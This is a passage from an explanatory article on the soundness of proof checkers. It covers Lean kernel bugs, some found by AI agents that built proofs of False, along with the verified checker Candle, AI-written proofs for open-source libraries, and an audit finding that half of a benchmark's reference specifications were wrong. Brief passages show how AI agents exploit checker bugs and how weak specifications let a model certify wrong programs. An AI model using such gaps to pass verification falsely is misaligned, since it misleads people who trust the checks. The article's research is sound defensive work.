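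The oddest bug involved equality. A kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, meaning that they are the same once fully worked out. Lean's procedure for this never accepts a false equality, but it sometimes rejects a true one. To save time, the kernel recorded the equalities it had established and combined them, so that from A = B and B = C it concluded that A = C. This inference is mathematically valid, but without the record the procedure might have rejected A = C, so the result now depended on which expressions the kernel had already compared.

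Lean's notes on version 4.33.1 describe how a proof could exploit this. When the kernel generates a recursor, it produces a statement of the induction principle and a rule for computing with it. A crafted definition made the statement include an induction hypothesis, the assumption that the result already holds for the smaller case, while the computation rule left it out. An OpenAI agent built two different proofs of False from this mismatch. The fix was to remember only the pairs that the kernel had compared.

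The other August bug concerns *proof irrelevance*, Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. The rule is safe only if nobody can extract data from a proof. Anthony Wang used the AI system Aristotle to find a 48-line test of this condition, which the arena lists as *Test "large-elim-param"*. The test defines a type that has two members, `tt` and `ff`, and can also be a proposition. As proofs, `tt` and `ff` are equal. If a checker also lets a program give different answers for them, those different answers must be equal, which is a contradiction.

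Lean's kernel had a test for whether an expression was a proposition, but the test gave the wrong answer when it could not simplify the expression, so the kernel treated a proof as data. In the arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"*, proof irrelevance makes two objects that carry different truth values equal, and reading off the values gives a proof of False. The developers corrected the test, then found a copy of the old version in another file.

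Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on this bug, while Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have it. One would expect the reverse, because Lean4Lean, unlike Nanoda, borrows from the official kernel. People who implement the same rules tend to find the same parts difficult, so they can make the same mistakes even when they write their code separately.

Version 4.33.1 also dealt with two problems below the level of logic. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory a proof could push the count past its maximum. Lean would then reuse memory that was still needed, which an attacker could turn into a proof of False. The second problem was that older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, produced wrong results in rare cases. Reading the kernel's source code would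 not have revealed either problem. Nanoda was safe from the first because it does not run on Lean's runtime system, and checkers that don't use GMP are safe from the second.

### A fake Fermat that left the kernel alone

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's last theorem that had a different cause. Its researchers were testing GPT-5.6 for code review when they found a mistake in the function that cuts a piece out of a string of text.

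Lean has two versions of this function: a logical definition, which the kernel uses in proofs, and fast compiled code. For a one-byte piece at a position far past the end of the string, the logical definition correctly returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The researchers used the phrase "a truly marvelous proof" as the string. They used the definition to prove that the piece was empty, and ran the compiled code to prove that it was the whole phrase. Together, these results made the empty string equal to a nonempty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's last theorem.

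The kernel made no error in this case. The proof used `native_decide`, a Lean command that settles a question by running compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom. That axiom appears when Lean prints the axioms behind the fake theorem. The Collatz disproof left no such trace, because the arena's reduced version of it uses no axioms.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem in the string function about three hours after the report. They took five days to make the compiled code agree with the definition in every case.

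### More kernels, or less in each one

De Moura's main conclusion from the Collatz case is that independent checking still works, because defeating it took two distinct bugs in two programs. He adds that people who rely on it need the current version of both. He and his colleagues had been arguing for multiple kernels for some time. In Lean's slides from June 2026, seven weeks before Kumar's proof, they argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. In July, both checkers accepted the proof for anyone who had not updated nanoda, so no disagreement exposed the bugs. Lean's developers have responded by promising to invest in more implementations and more testing.

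Most of this work becomes visible in the Lean Kernel Arena, whose organisers turn each new exploit into a test for every checker. An older page for the checker *sonanoda* shows 49 invalid proofs, about half as many as in late November. Nanoda rejected all the November proofs, but nine entries accepted at least one. One of those entries, metalean-fast, accepted the test based on the Collatz disproof.

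There are fewer independent checkers than entries. Sonanoda began as a copy of nanoda's code, and several other entries are versions of one program. Their mistakes also tend to coincide. Metalean-slow accepts four of the invalid proofs, and metalean-fast accepts the same four plus the Collatz one, so running both would catch nothing that metalean-slow alone misses.

Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew a different lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He thinks that Lean's kernel does too much, since it contains the machinery for inductive types, nested types and recursive functions, all of which has to be right. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find a monstrous new one tomorrow. In the slides for his talk *Lean*, de Moura says that his audience needs to trust only the small kernel. It is small compared with other software, but it has thousands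 of lines of C++. The kernel of HOL Light, a prover in the same tradition as Isabelle, has about 500 lines.

The HOL systems need so few rules because they build inductive types from simpler ones. When a user defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs it from existing types and then proves the induction principle with the same rules as any other proof. If that program failed to handle a phantom argument, the user might get an error message but, as with any other faulty shortcut in HOL, never a false theorem.

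This design has drawbacks. Lean's kernel can evaluate a recursive function while checking a proof, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step of the calculation with its primitive rules, which is much slower. Lean also keeps the whole proof as an object that it can export, which makes independent checkers possible. HOL systems usually keep only the theorem and discard the steps of its proof. Their developers can record the steps for another program to check, but this takes extra work and a lot of storage. A user who moves from Lean to a HOL system therefore gets a smaller kernel but, in practice, fewer independent checks.

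On the logical bugs, the events of the summer mostly support Paulson. The skipped phantom arguments and the mismatched recursors both came from machinery that a HOL kernel doesn't contain, and the confusion of proofs with data depends on features of Lean's type theory that HOL lacks. The correct behaviour of this machinery isn't always clear. While the developers were fixing bug 14576, Arthur Adjedj pointed out a related kind of definition that the fix did not cover. Nobody has derived False from it, and the arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* doesn't settle whether a checker should accept it. In late November the official kernel rejected it and nanoda accepted it. The arena has 30 tests with no agreed answer, and when two checkers disagree on one of these, nobody can tell from the disagreement which checker is wrong, or whether either is.

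Paulson's case is weaker on the memory and arithmetic bugs. A kernel of 500 lines still depends on a compiler, a runtime system and a library for large numbers, and shrinking the kernel doesn't fix bugs in those. A second checker built on different software helps. Paulson had also written in July that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. A month later, nanoda rejected both of the OpenAI agent's proofs based on the equality bug. This isn't quite a counterexample, since the search exposed the bug before nanoda was involved, but running nanoda would have protected a user who received one of those proofs.

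Lean's developers have also taken a step in Paulson's direction without making the kernel smaller. Until August, the kernel installed the recursors it generated without checking them, on the assumption that its code was correct. Version 4.33.1 checks that each recursor has a proper type and that its computation rules agree with that type. The mismatch behind the equality exploits would now cause an error even if the kernel's record of equalities were still faulty. The code that generates recursors is as complicated as before, but the kernel now checks its output for this kind of mistake, much as it checks a user's proof.

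## Candle, a proof checker that has itself been proved sound

Lean's developers fixed the soundness bugs reported in the summer of 2026, but, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out, nobody has proved that the official kernel contains no others. Candle, a checker for a simpler logic, has been proved sound down to the machine code that the processor runs.

Candle is a copy of HOL Light, and the proof of its soundness took sixteen years. Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, verified a model of its kernel in 2006. Ramana Kumar, who later published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, then worked with Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens to extend the work to definitions and to running code. Oskar Abrahamsson finished Candle in 2022 with Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell.

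### Harrison's model of the kernel

In 2006 HOL Light's kernel had about 400 lines of OCaml code. Anyone who knew the language could read it in an afternoon, but earlier HOL systems also had small kernels, and people had still found soundness bugs in them. Harrison writes in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that almost all the bugs in the code had involved renaming variables.

A short example shows how such a bug leads to a contradiction. In HOL every variable has a type, and two variables with the same name but different types are different variables. Let x:bool be a variable for a truth value, and x:α a variable of some type α that nobody has specified yet. The function λx:bool. x:α takes a truth value, ignores it and returns the other x. Since it returns the same thing for every input, HOL proves

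(λx:bool. x:α) true = (λx:bool. x:α) false.

One of HOL's rules lets the user replace α by any type. If the kernel simply writes bool in place of α, the two variables become the same. The function now returns its input, and the theorem becomes true = false. A correct kernel detects the clash and first renames the function's own variable, for example to x′. Harrison worried most about HOL Light's code for this step, which was intricate. When it found a clash, it raised an exception, backed up to the right place, renamed the variable and tried again.

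He copied the kernel's functions into HOL as mathematical definitions and interpreted HOL using sets. Each type stands for a nonempty set, and each term for a member of its type's set. The type bool stands for a set with two members, true and false, and a function type stands for the set of all functions from one set to another. He then used the same kind of induction as for the calculus of three rules to prove that HOL's ten rules derive only formulas true under this interpretation, and HOL Light itself checked the proof.

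The model did not exactly match the real kernel. It left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and it treated the OCaml code as mathematics, so Harrison had to represent exceptions as ordinary results. He also knew of a flaw that the model could not capture. OCaml at the time allowed a program to change a string of text after creating it, and HOL Light stored the names of constants as strings, so a program could in principle take a genuine theorem and change the names inside it.

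### What Gödel's theorem rules out

HOL's axiom of infinity makes one of its basic types infinite. Call this type N. Then N→bool is the type of subsets of N, (N→bool)→bool is the type of sets of those subsets, and so on. Each type is larger than the one before it. To interpret the whole logic, Harrison needed a single collection large enough to contain the entire series. HOL can describe each type in the series, but it can't prove that such a collection exists.

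A cleverer construction would not have helped, because of *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is that if a consistent theory T contains basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs, then T cannot prove Con(T), the statement that no proof in T ends in a contradiction.

The argument uses a sentence G that is equivalent, in T, to "T does not prove G".

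1. Suppose T proves G. Since T contains enough arithmetic to check that proof, it also proves "T proves G", which is the negation of G. So T is inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if T is consistent, T does not prove G. But that is what G says, so if T is consistent, G is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 need only reasoning that is available inside T, so T proves Con(T) → G.
4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

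HOL meets the conditions of the theorem. An interpretation of all of HOL would show that HOL is consistent, so HOL cannot prove that one exists (unless it is inconsistent). Harrison proved two nearby results instead:

- HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL)
- HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞)

The sign ⊢ means "proves". In the first result, I is the new axiom that there is a set size ι, larger than the size of N, such that whenever κ is smaller than ι, so is 2^κ, the number of subsets of a set of size κ. Starting from N and repeatedly taking the set of all subsets never reaches size ι, so a collection of that size has room for every type in the series. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics, proves that such a size exists, so few mathematicians would consider the axiom risky. But HOL cannot prove it, as Gödel's theorem requires.

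The second result needs no new axiom because it drops the axiom of infinity, ∞, from the logic under examination. The basic types can then be finite, which makes all the types built from them finite too, and HOL can prove that a collection large enough to contain them all exists. This result is more useful for finding bugs because the derivation of true = false above never uses the axiom of infinity. If Harrison's model had contained that bug, HOL − ∞ would have been inconsistent, and his proof would have failed.

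In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016), Kumar, Arthan and colleagues made the assumption about sets a condition of the soundness theorem instead of adding it to HOL as an axiom. They write is_set_theory(∈) to mean that an arbitrary relation ∈ satisfies all the axioms of Zermelo's set theory, which is weaker than ZF, except the axiom of infinity. Their proof that HOL's rules are sound assumes only this condition.

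They also show that the condition can hold, by using ordinary numbers as sets. In their example, n is a member of m if the binary digit of m in position n is 1, counting from the right and starting at 0. The number 11 is 1011 in binary, so its members are 0, 1 and 3. Every set in this example is finite, so it can't interpret an infinite type. To prove the full logic consistent, Kumar and colleagues have to assume an infinite set as well:

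is_set_theory(∈) ∧ (some set is infinite) ⇒ HOL is consistent.

HOL cannot prove that any relation meets both conditions, so the "if" has to stay. Candle inherits both assumptions.

How much a soundness proof must assume depends on the checker's logic. Myreen and Jared Davis had earlier verified Milawa, a theorem prover with a weaker logic, down to its machine code. HOL is strong enough to prove Milawa sound without any assumption about sets.

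*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains why consistency is enough to guarantee that one large class of theorems is true, even though a consistent theory can still prove some false statements. Suppose T proves that no whole number has a certain property, and a computer can test any given number for it. If the theorem were false, some number would have the property. T could then prove that it does by going through the test step by step, and so T would contradict itself. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind.

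### From the rules to the machine code

Proving that a logic is sound does not prove that a program implementing it is sound, so Candle's developers had to connect the two. They first showed that the logic's rules are sound in a version of HOL that includes definitions.

Kumar and colleagues call an interpretation a *model* of a theory if it makes all the theory's axioms true. A conclusion c is valid, given hypotheses h, if in every model c is true for all values of the variables that make h true. With ⊢ for "derivable" and ⊨ for "valid", the soundness theorem is

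is_set_theory(∈) ⇒ (h ⊢ c ⇒ h ⊨ c).

The proof again takes the rules one at a time.

A definition can make a logic unsound because it adds an axiom. An early version of HOL accepted definitions that mentioned a type variable missing from the type of the new constant. Suppose a user defines c to be the statement "any two things of type α are equal". The constant c is a truth value, so its type is bool, which doesn't mention α. Replacing α by a type with one member makes c true, but replacing it by bool makes the same c false, so the user can prove true = false.

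Kumar and colleagues require every type variable in a definition to appear in the type of the constant. Under this and some other conditions, they prove that any model of the theory before the definition can be extended to a model of the theory after it. A definition therefore can't introduce a contradiction. But users can also add their own axioms, and no theorem can guarantee that those are true.

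The next link connects the rules to the kernel's code. Candle's kernel is written in CakeML, a programming language similar to OCaml. CakeML has a formal definition of what every program does, and its compiler comes with a proof of correctness. One of HOL's rules, ASSUME, says that any formula follows from itself. In simplified form, its code is:

```
fun assume tm =
  if type_of tm = bool
  then Sequent ([tm], tm)
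  else raise Fail "not a proposition"
```

`Sequent` builds a theorem from a list of hypotheses and a conclusion. Kumar and colleagues proved that if `tm` is a well-formed term, the function either fails or returns a theorem that the rules can derive. They proved a similar statement for every function in the kernel. These proofs are about functions written in HOL. A tool then translated each function into CakeML and produced a proof that the CakeML code computes the same result.

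### Why the user can't forge a theorem

People use HOL Light by writing programs that call the kernel, so a sound kernel is not enough. A program might create a theorem without going through the kernel, perhaps with a trick like changing the strings. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) extended the soundness proof to the whole system, including any code the user types in.

The soundness argument covers everything in the program's memory, where every theorem is derivable at the start. Most steps of a program only copy or combine existing values, so they create no new theorems. A step that calls a kernel function may create one, but the proofs about the kernel show that this theorem is derivable too. The only other way to create a theorem would be to use `Sequent` directly, and Candle rejects any user code that does so.

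CakeML's formal definition keeps almost no record of types while a program runs, so it did not guarantee that `assume` would receive a term. The developers solved this by adding a line that inspects the argument and does nothing with the result (Abrahamsson, 2022, *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*). Under the formal definition, the line would fail on anything but a term, which is what the proof needs. The compiler removes the line as dead code, so it adds no running time.

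A user can also print the text "⊢ false" without proving anything, so the guarantee covers only one output channel, which only the kernel can write to. The kernel prints each theorem there in a clumsy but unambiguous notation, along with the definitions and axioms it depends on, so a reader can see whether someone has added an axiom.

Candle reads, compiles and runs the user's code in a loop while Candle itself is running. The developers only had to prove that this loop never reaches a state for which CakeML's definition gives no next step, because the definition would guarantee nothing beyond that point. They didn't have to prove that the loop does what users want.

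The last step of the proof covers the compiler. Abrahamsson and his colleagues ran the CakeML compiler on Candle inside HOL4, which produced the machine code and a theorem that this code is the compiler's output. The compiler's correctness theorem then shows that the machine code behaves only in ways the source program allows, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. Stopping early may leave a true statement unproved, but it doesn't make the checker unsound.

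### The end theorem

Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025), in *Candle*, an extended version of the 2022 paper, summarise the result as a guarantee that every fact the machine code exports is valid in HOL. In symbols, with the names shortened, the theorem about the machine code is

```
ready(m) ∧ r ∈ runs(m)  ⇒  r ≠ Fail ∧ ∀e ∈ events(r). ok(e)

ok(e)  means:  channel(e) = kernel  ⇒
               ∃Γ t. (Γ ⊢ t) ∧ text(e) = print(Γ, t)
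```

Here m is a state of the processor with Candle correctly loaded into memory, and r is any possible run of the processor from that state. By the theorem, no run goes outside CakeML's definition, and any text on the kernel's channel is the printed form of some theorem t and context Γ, where t is derivable from the definitions and axioms listed in Γ.

This theorem assumes nothing about sets, because it is only about what the rules can derive. The assumption is_set_theory(∈) is needed to go from "derivable" to "valid". But if Γ had no models, every formula would count as valid in it, so a reader also needs to know that Γ has a model. If Γ consists of HOL's three axioms plus any definitions, it has a model provided that is_set_theory(∈) holds and there is an infinite set.

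The soundness proof did not make checking impractically slow. Before Candle, Abrahamsson verified a smaller program that uses the same kernel to check recorded proofs. It processed 1.7 million proof commands in about ten seconds. On average it took 4.7 times as long as the fastest build of an existing unverified tool, and it spent about half its time reading and writing data. Verification did not ensure that the program proved the theorem the user intended. The user could not tell it which theorem to expect, so if something went wrong when recording the proof, it could correctly prove a different one.

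### What still has to be trusted

| Part of the trusted base | What could be wrong |
|---|---|
| HOL4 | It checked all the proofs about Candle, and a bug could have let it accept a false one. |
| The model of the processor | People wrote this description of what each instruction does, and a real chip may differ from it. |
| The hardware | A chip can be faulty even if its design is right. |
| The operating system and some C code | They load Candle and carry the kernel's output to the screen. |
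| The assumption about sets | Perhaps no relation satisfies all of Zermelo's axioms. |
| The definitions of "derivable" and "valid" | They may not match what people mean by HOL. |

The C code is easy to overlook. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists a C compiler among the requirements and identifies the C function to edit to redirect the kernel's output. A bad edit to that function could make Candle print anything, and the end theorem would still be true of the machine code it describes.

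There is more reason to trust some of these parts than others. The processor models were not made specially for CakeML, so other users have had a chance to find mistakes in them. *Verified compilation on a verified processor* (2019), another CakeML paper, extends this kind of proof to the design of a chip, but Candle runs on ordinary x86-64 processors, whose designs have no such proof.

The definition of "valid" is short enough to read, but reading it may not reveal every error. Arthan had earlier written a formal semantics for ProofPower, another HOL system, without proving anything about it. When he and his colleagues later worked on the proofs for HOL Light, they found several errors in the ProofPower semantics. A wrong definition usually makes some step of the soundness proof fail, so a completed proof is evidence that the definitions are right.

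### The objection that this goes in a circle

HOL4 is a larger program than Candle's kernel, and nobody has verified it to the same degree. Candle's soundness proof therefore faces Pollack's difficulty that believing a proof requires a checker one already trusts, and having a checker verify itself would be circular.

Harrison answered that a bug nobody had noticed anywhere else was unlikely to show up by chance in the proof of consistency. He also pointed out that HOL Light can export its proofs to be checked by Isabelle, which has a quite different internal design. Kumar and colleagues say much the same about HOL4, which they regard as a tool for organising the proof.

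These answers treat a bug in the checker as an accident. In his slides for the same work, Harrison describes the "robust" view that bugs in theorem provers are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. That view was reasonable in 2006, but the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture has shown that a search can find and exploit such a bug.

Candle's design helps here for a reason that none of these authors gives. When someone finds a bug in Lean's kernel, they can write a new proof that exploits it. When someone finds a bug in HOL4, they can prove false theorems in HOL4, but this gives them no way to prove one in Candle. HOL4 checked the proof about Candle before they arrived, and they can't change it. They need an actual error in Candle, and the soundness proof shows that there is none, unless its authors stumbled on a bug in HOL4 without noticing, and at just the point where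 Candle was wrong. (This argument would be weaker if an AI model had found the soundness proof by trying things until HOL4 accepted one.)

Replacing one trusted part with several reduces the risk of error only if the new parts have a lower combined risk. Suppose six parts replace one that has a 2% chance of hiding a serious error. If each new part has a 0.2% chance, the total risk is at most 1.2%, but if each has a 0.5% chance, the total could be as high as 3%. The gain depends on whether people can check the new parts better than the old one. For Candle, they probably can. A logician can read the definition of "valid" without knowing anything about processors, an engineer can test the processor model against real chips, and anyone can rerun the soundness proof. HOL Light's users have to trust its kernel as well as the OCaml compiler and runtime system, which are far more complex than the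 kernel.

The assumption about sets leads to a different kind of regress, and here the objection is right. Proving HOL consistent requires a stronger theory, proving that theory consistent requires a still stronger one, and so on. Someone who doubts that HOL is consistent has at least as much reason to doubt the theory that proves it, so the proof should not reassure them. The same obstacle affects reflection principles, which Benja Fallenstein and Kumar studied in HOL in 2015. But few HOL users have this worry. They want to know whether the kernel renames variables correctly, and the proof is useful for that even though it relies on set theory.

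Kumar and colleagues suggest running the soundness proof through the verified checker itself. They admit that this could not show the checker is sound, because a checker that accepted everything would accept its own soundness proof.

### What a verified kernel can safely contain

Paulson argues for small kernels on the grounds that every feature in a kernel is another place for a bug. A soundness proof weakens this argument, because a feature proved sound doesn't add the same risk. Abrahamsson and Myreen relied on such a proof when they gave Candle a fast rule for computation, which HOL Light lacks. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025) describes how the developers then copied the rule into HOL4, where it made running the CakeML compiler inside the logic about ten times faster. They made minor changes along the way, so the copy in HOL4 is only believed to be sound, though that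 belief rests on a proof about nearly identical code.

*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) shows the usual alternative, with a Lean proof that relies on 25 programs to carry out large finite calculations outside Lean's kernel. Readers therefore have to trust Lean's compiler and interpreter as well as the kernel. Lean4Lean can't re-check this proof as it stands because it doesn't support the feature that runs the programs.

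### Lean and Rocq

Lean is harder to prove sound than Candle, partly because its kernel handles inductive types and partly because its logic is stronger. Zermelo's set theory is enough to interpret HOL. Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ZF, according to *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), so by Gödel's theorem, proving it consistent requires assuming more than ZF.

Carneiro (2024) took the first steps in *Lean4Lean* by writing a complete checker for Lean in Lean itself, which makes it possible to state and prove theorems about the checker's code. The checker takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel and can check all of mathlib. Carneiro also began to formalise Lean's type theory and to prove that the code follows it. The soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron go further, but unlike Candle's, they require trusting the compilers.

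For Rocq, the main project is MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, which describes Rocq's logic inside Rocq. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues proved that a checker for the core of this logic accepts only proofs that the rules allow. A 2025 version also proves that the checker accepts every such proof. These results correspond to the link between Candle's rules and its kernel code. Sozeau and colleagues assume that every computation in the logic eventually ends, rather than interpreting the logic in set theory. The logic's consistency follows from this assumption, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq can't prove the assumption.

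MetaRocq's checker is separate from the kernel that people use when they run Rocq. That kernel is an OCaml program without a soundness proof, and it accepted Stérin's proofs of False.

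## Software libraries with AI-written correctness proofs

Candle is supposed to print only theorems, a requirement its developers could state in one line. Most software is harder to specify, and for decades proofs about it took so much work that few people attempted them. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the operating-system kernel seL4, verified in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic and a verification company called Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. AI models have greatly reduced the work of producing proofs, but someone still has to decide which properties to prove.

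### From a program to a theorem

A theorem about a program is really about a *model* of it, a mathematical object that represents what the program does on each input. The specification is a statement about this model, usually that the output has a certain property for every input. The proof must show that every run of the model meets the specification.

For a program written in Lean, the program's definition also serves as the model. Here is one that sorts a list of numbers:

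```
def put (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: put x ys

def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => put x (sort xs)
```

The notation `y :: ys` means a list that starts with y and continues with ys. The program sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts that number in its correct place.

Suppose the specification requires the output to be in order, meaning that no number is greater than the next. The proof is by induction on the length of the input. The empty list is in order. For a longer input, assume `sort xs` is in order. `put` moves x past all the numbers smaller than x and stops at the first one that isn't, so everything before x is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. The result is therefore in order, and this holds for all infinitely many possible inputs.

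A program that returns the empty list for every input also meets this specification, and the proof is even shorter. The checker would be right to accept it. The mistake is in the specification, which doesn't require the output to contain the numbers from the input, and adding that requirement takes some care:

| Specification | A wrong program that meets it | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
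| The output is in order. | Return the empty list. | [] |
| It is also as long as the input. | Return a list of zeros. | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains only numbers from the input. | Repeat the first number. | [3, 3, 3] |
| It also contains every number from the input. | Keep one copy of each number and fill up with copies of the smallest. | [1, 1, 3] |
| The output is in order, and each number occurs in it as often as in the input. | There is none. | The only possible output is [1, 3, 3]. |

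The last specification works because only one ordered list has the right number of copies of each number. The copies of the smallest number have to come first, then those of the next smallest, and so on. This is a theorem that Lean can check. The program above meets the specification, since `put` adds exactly one copy of x. But the specification still doesn't cover speed. A program that tries every order until it finds the right one would also meet it, and for 20 numbers it might have to try 2.4 billion billion orders.

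The formal model of a program can be wrong too. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, so it is easy to prove that (a + b)/2 lies between a and b. A program that stores numbers as unsigned 32-bit integers can't hold anything above 4,294,967,295, and larger sums wrap around from zero. For 3,000,000,000 and 3,000,000,002, it would give a midpoint of 852,516,353. The theorem is true, but it doesn't apply to the program's 32-bit arithmetic.

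### 123 libraries and one property

The October project avoided this gap by working on compiled code. Claude proved properties of the instructions that a processor runs, not of the source code (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing* open-source software, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library already had small test programs that pass an input to it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned 239 of these programs into theorems. Each theorem states essentially that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (a read or write outside the memory it is allowed to use) or a failed assertion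 (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and Rocq checked them. A library that crashes on some input has no such proof, so Claude had to repair the bugs it found before it could prove the theorem for the corrected code. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years:

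- a counter that could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory during decompression
- an error in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
- an out-of-bounds read that depends on the order of operations on open files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular parser for XML files
- a logical error that let a program get around a restriction on loading files.

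The image decoder shows why fuzzing misses such bugs. Fuzzers favour small inputs because they run faster, and no small input triggers this one.

Claude's proofs are 900 times as long as seL4's, but they establish a weaker property. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code behaves as a detailed description of the kernel requires, while Claude's theorems show only that certain programs don't crash. An image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every file would satisfy them, and so would one patched to reject every file, so the maintainers still need ordinary tests for any patch they accept. If a test program calls only one of a library's functions, the theorem doesn't cover the others.

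A modest property like "it doesn't crash" has the advantage of meaning the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML parser, so a reader who learns the definition once can understand the main claim of all 239 theorems. Claude also had little freedom to choose something easy to prove, because the test programs already existed.

The theorems apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips, where a compiler produces different instructions and may introduce different bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, likes the approach because it removes the need to trust a compiler or to model every programming language separately. But he thinks people must still trust a huge amount, including the models of the processor and of Linux. They must also trust Rocq, despite Stérin's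 proofs of False. Keles wants people to name the verified properties instead of speaking of "formally verified software".

### lean-zip and the code around its proofs

The OSS-Fuzz libraries were existing code. For lean-zip, ten AI agents wrote a new compression library in Lean and proved it correct. It does the same job as zlib, a library that programs everywhere use to compress data. One of its main theorems, with the names shortened, is:

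```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back.

On its own, this theorem has the same weakness as "the output is in order". If `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, they would satisfy it without compressing anything. The library's other proofs, about the DEFLATE compression format and the checksums, should exclude such a pair. The round-trip theorem also covers only data that `compress` produced, whereas an attacker can send a decompressor any file.

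*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an outsider's test of the library. The tester removed the theorems and documentation before asking a Claude agent to look for bugs, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code almost 106 million times. They found no memory errors in the code that Lean compiled from the library, but the test revealed two faults elsewhere.

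One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip used this number without checking it. If a 156-byte file recorded a size of several exabytes, the program would ask for more memory than the computer had and crash. The standard unzip program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

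The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could read far more data than that into them. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this bug, and a 156-byte ZIP file was again enough to trigger it.

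A proof about the archive reader could have exposed the first fault if somebody had thought to require that the reader check the stated size. The same check would have stopped the malicious ZIP file from reaching the runtime bug. But no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed that bug, because an array in Lean's logic is a sequence of bytes that doesn't occupy memory.

In 2011 the Csmith project had already found the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler, with bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation passes.

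### Errors in half of a benchmark's specifications

The archive reader had no specification, which is easy to notice. A wrong specification is harder to spot. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found many wrong specifications in its audit of CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems that tests whether AI models can write verified code in Lean.

Each problem comes with an English description and a formal *reference specification* written by a person. The model must first write its own specification from the English description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, no system completed both parts for more than one problem.

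Sosso and colleagues gave the whole set of problems to three AI agents, one built on Kimi K2.5, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that failed to prove two specifications equivalent could report that one was wrong, or that they captured different but reasonable readings of the English, but it had to support the report with an argument or a counterexample. The auditors inspected Claude's results, combined its verdicts from several runs and sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted all of them.

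Of the 161 reference specifications, 80 were arguably wrong. Four problems were impossible to solve because of errors in other fixed parts, and for 13 more the English allowed a reading that differed from the reference. The reference specifications tended to require too little, for example by allowing the program to do anything with unusual inputs. An earlier check that ran specifications on generated test cases had flagged only 18 problems, 16 of them because the specification required too little of the output.

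The figure of one half comes from a benchmark of short exercises, and specifications for important software usually get more attention. But these were small problems, people had written the specifications with care for a published benchmark, and half were still wrong. A model could prove a wrong program "correct" against such a reference, or lose marks for a specification that was better than the reference. On Claude's first run, the audit judged 147 of its specifications to be fair readings of the English, but Claude could prove only 59 equivalent to the reference. (The verdicts on Claude's own specifications are less certain than those on the references, because they are the agents' own judgements, and CLEVER's authors did not review them.)

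Another weakness of comparing a specification with a reference is that two specifications are equivalent whenever no program can meet either one. For example, if one requires an output that is both even and odd, and the other requires an output that is greater than itself, a checker will accept a proof that they are equivalent.

Ambiguous English led to mismatches even when the reference was sound. For each of 105 unresolved problems, the auditors asked Claude to write up to four specifications, one for each reasonable reading. The references for 24 of these problems were sound, but Claude's specifications matched only nine of them.

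### Specifications that are false on purpose

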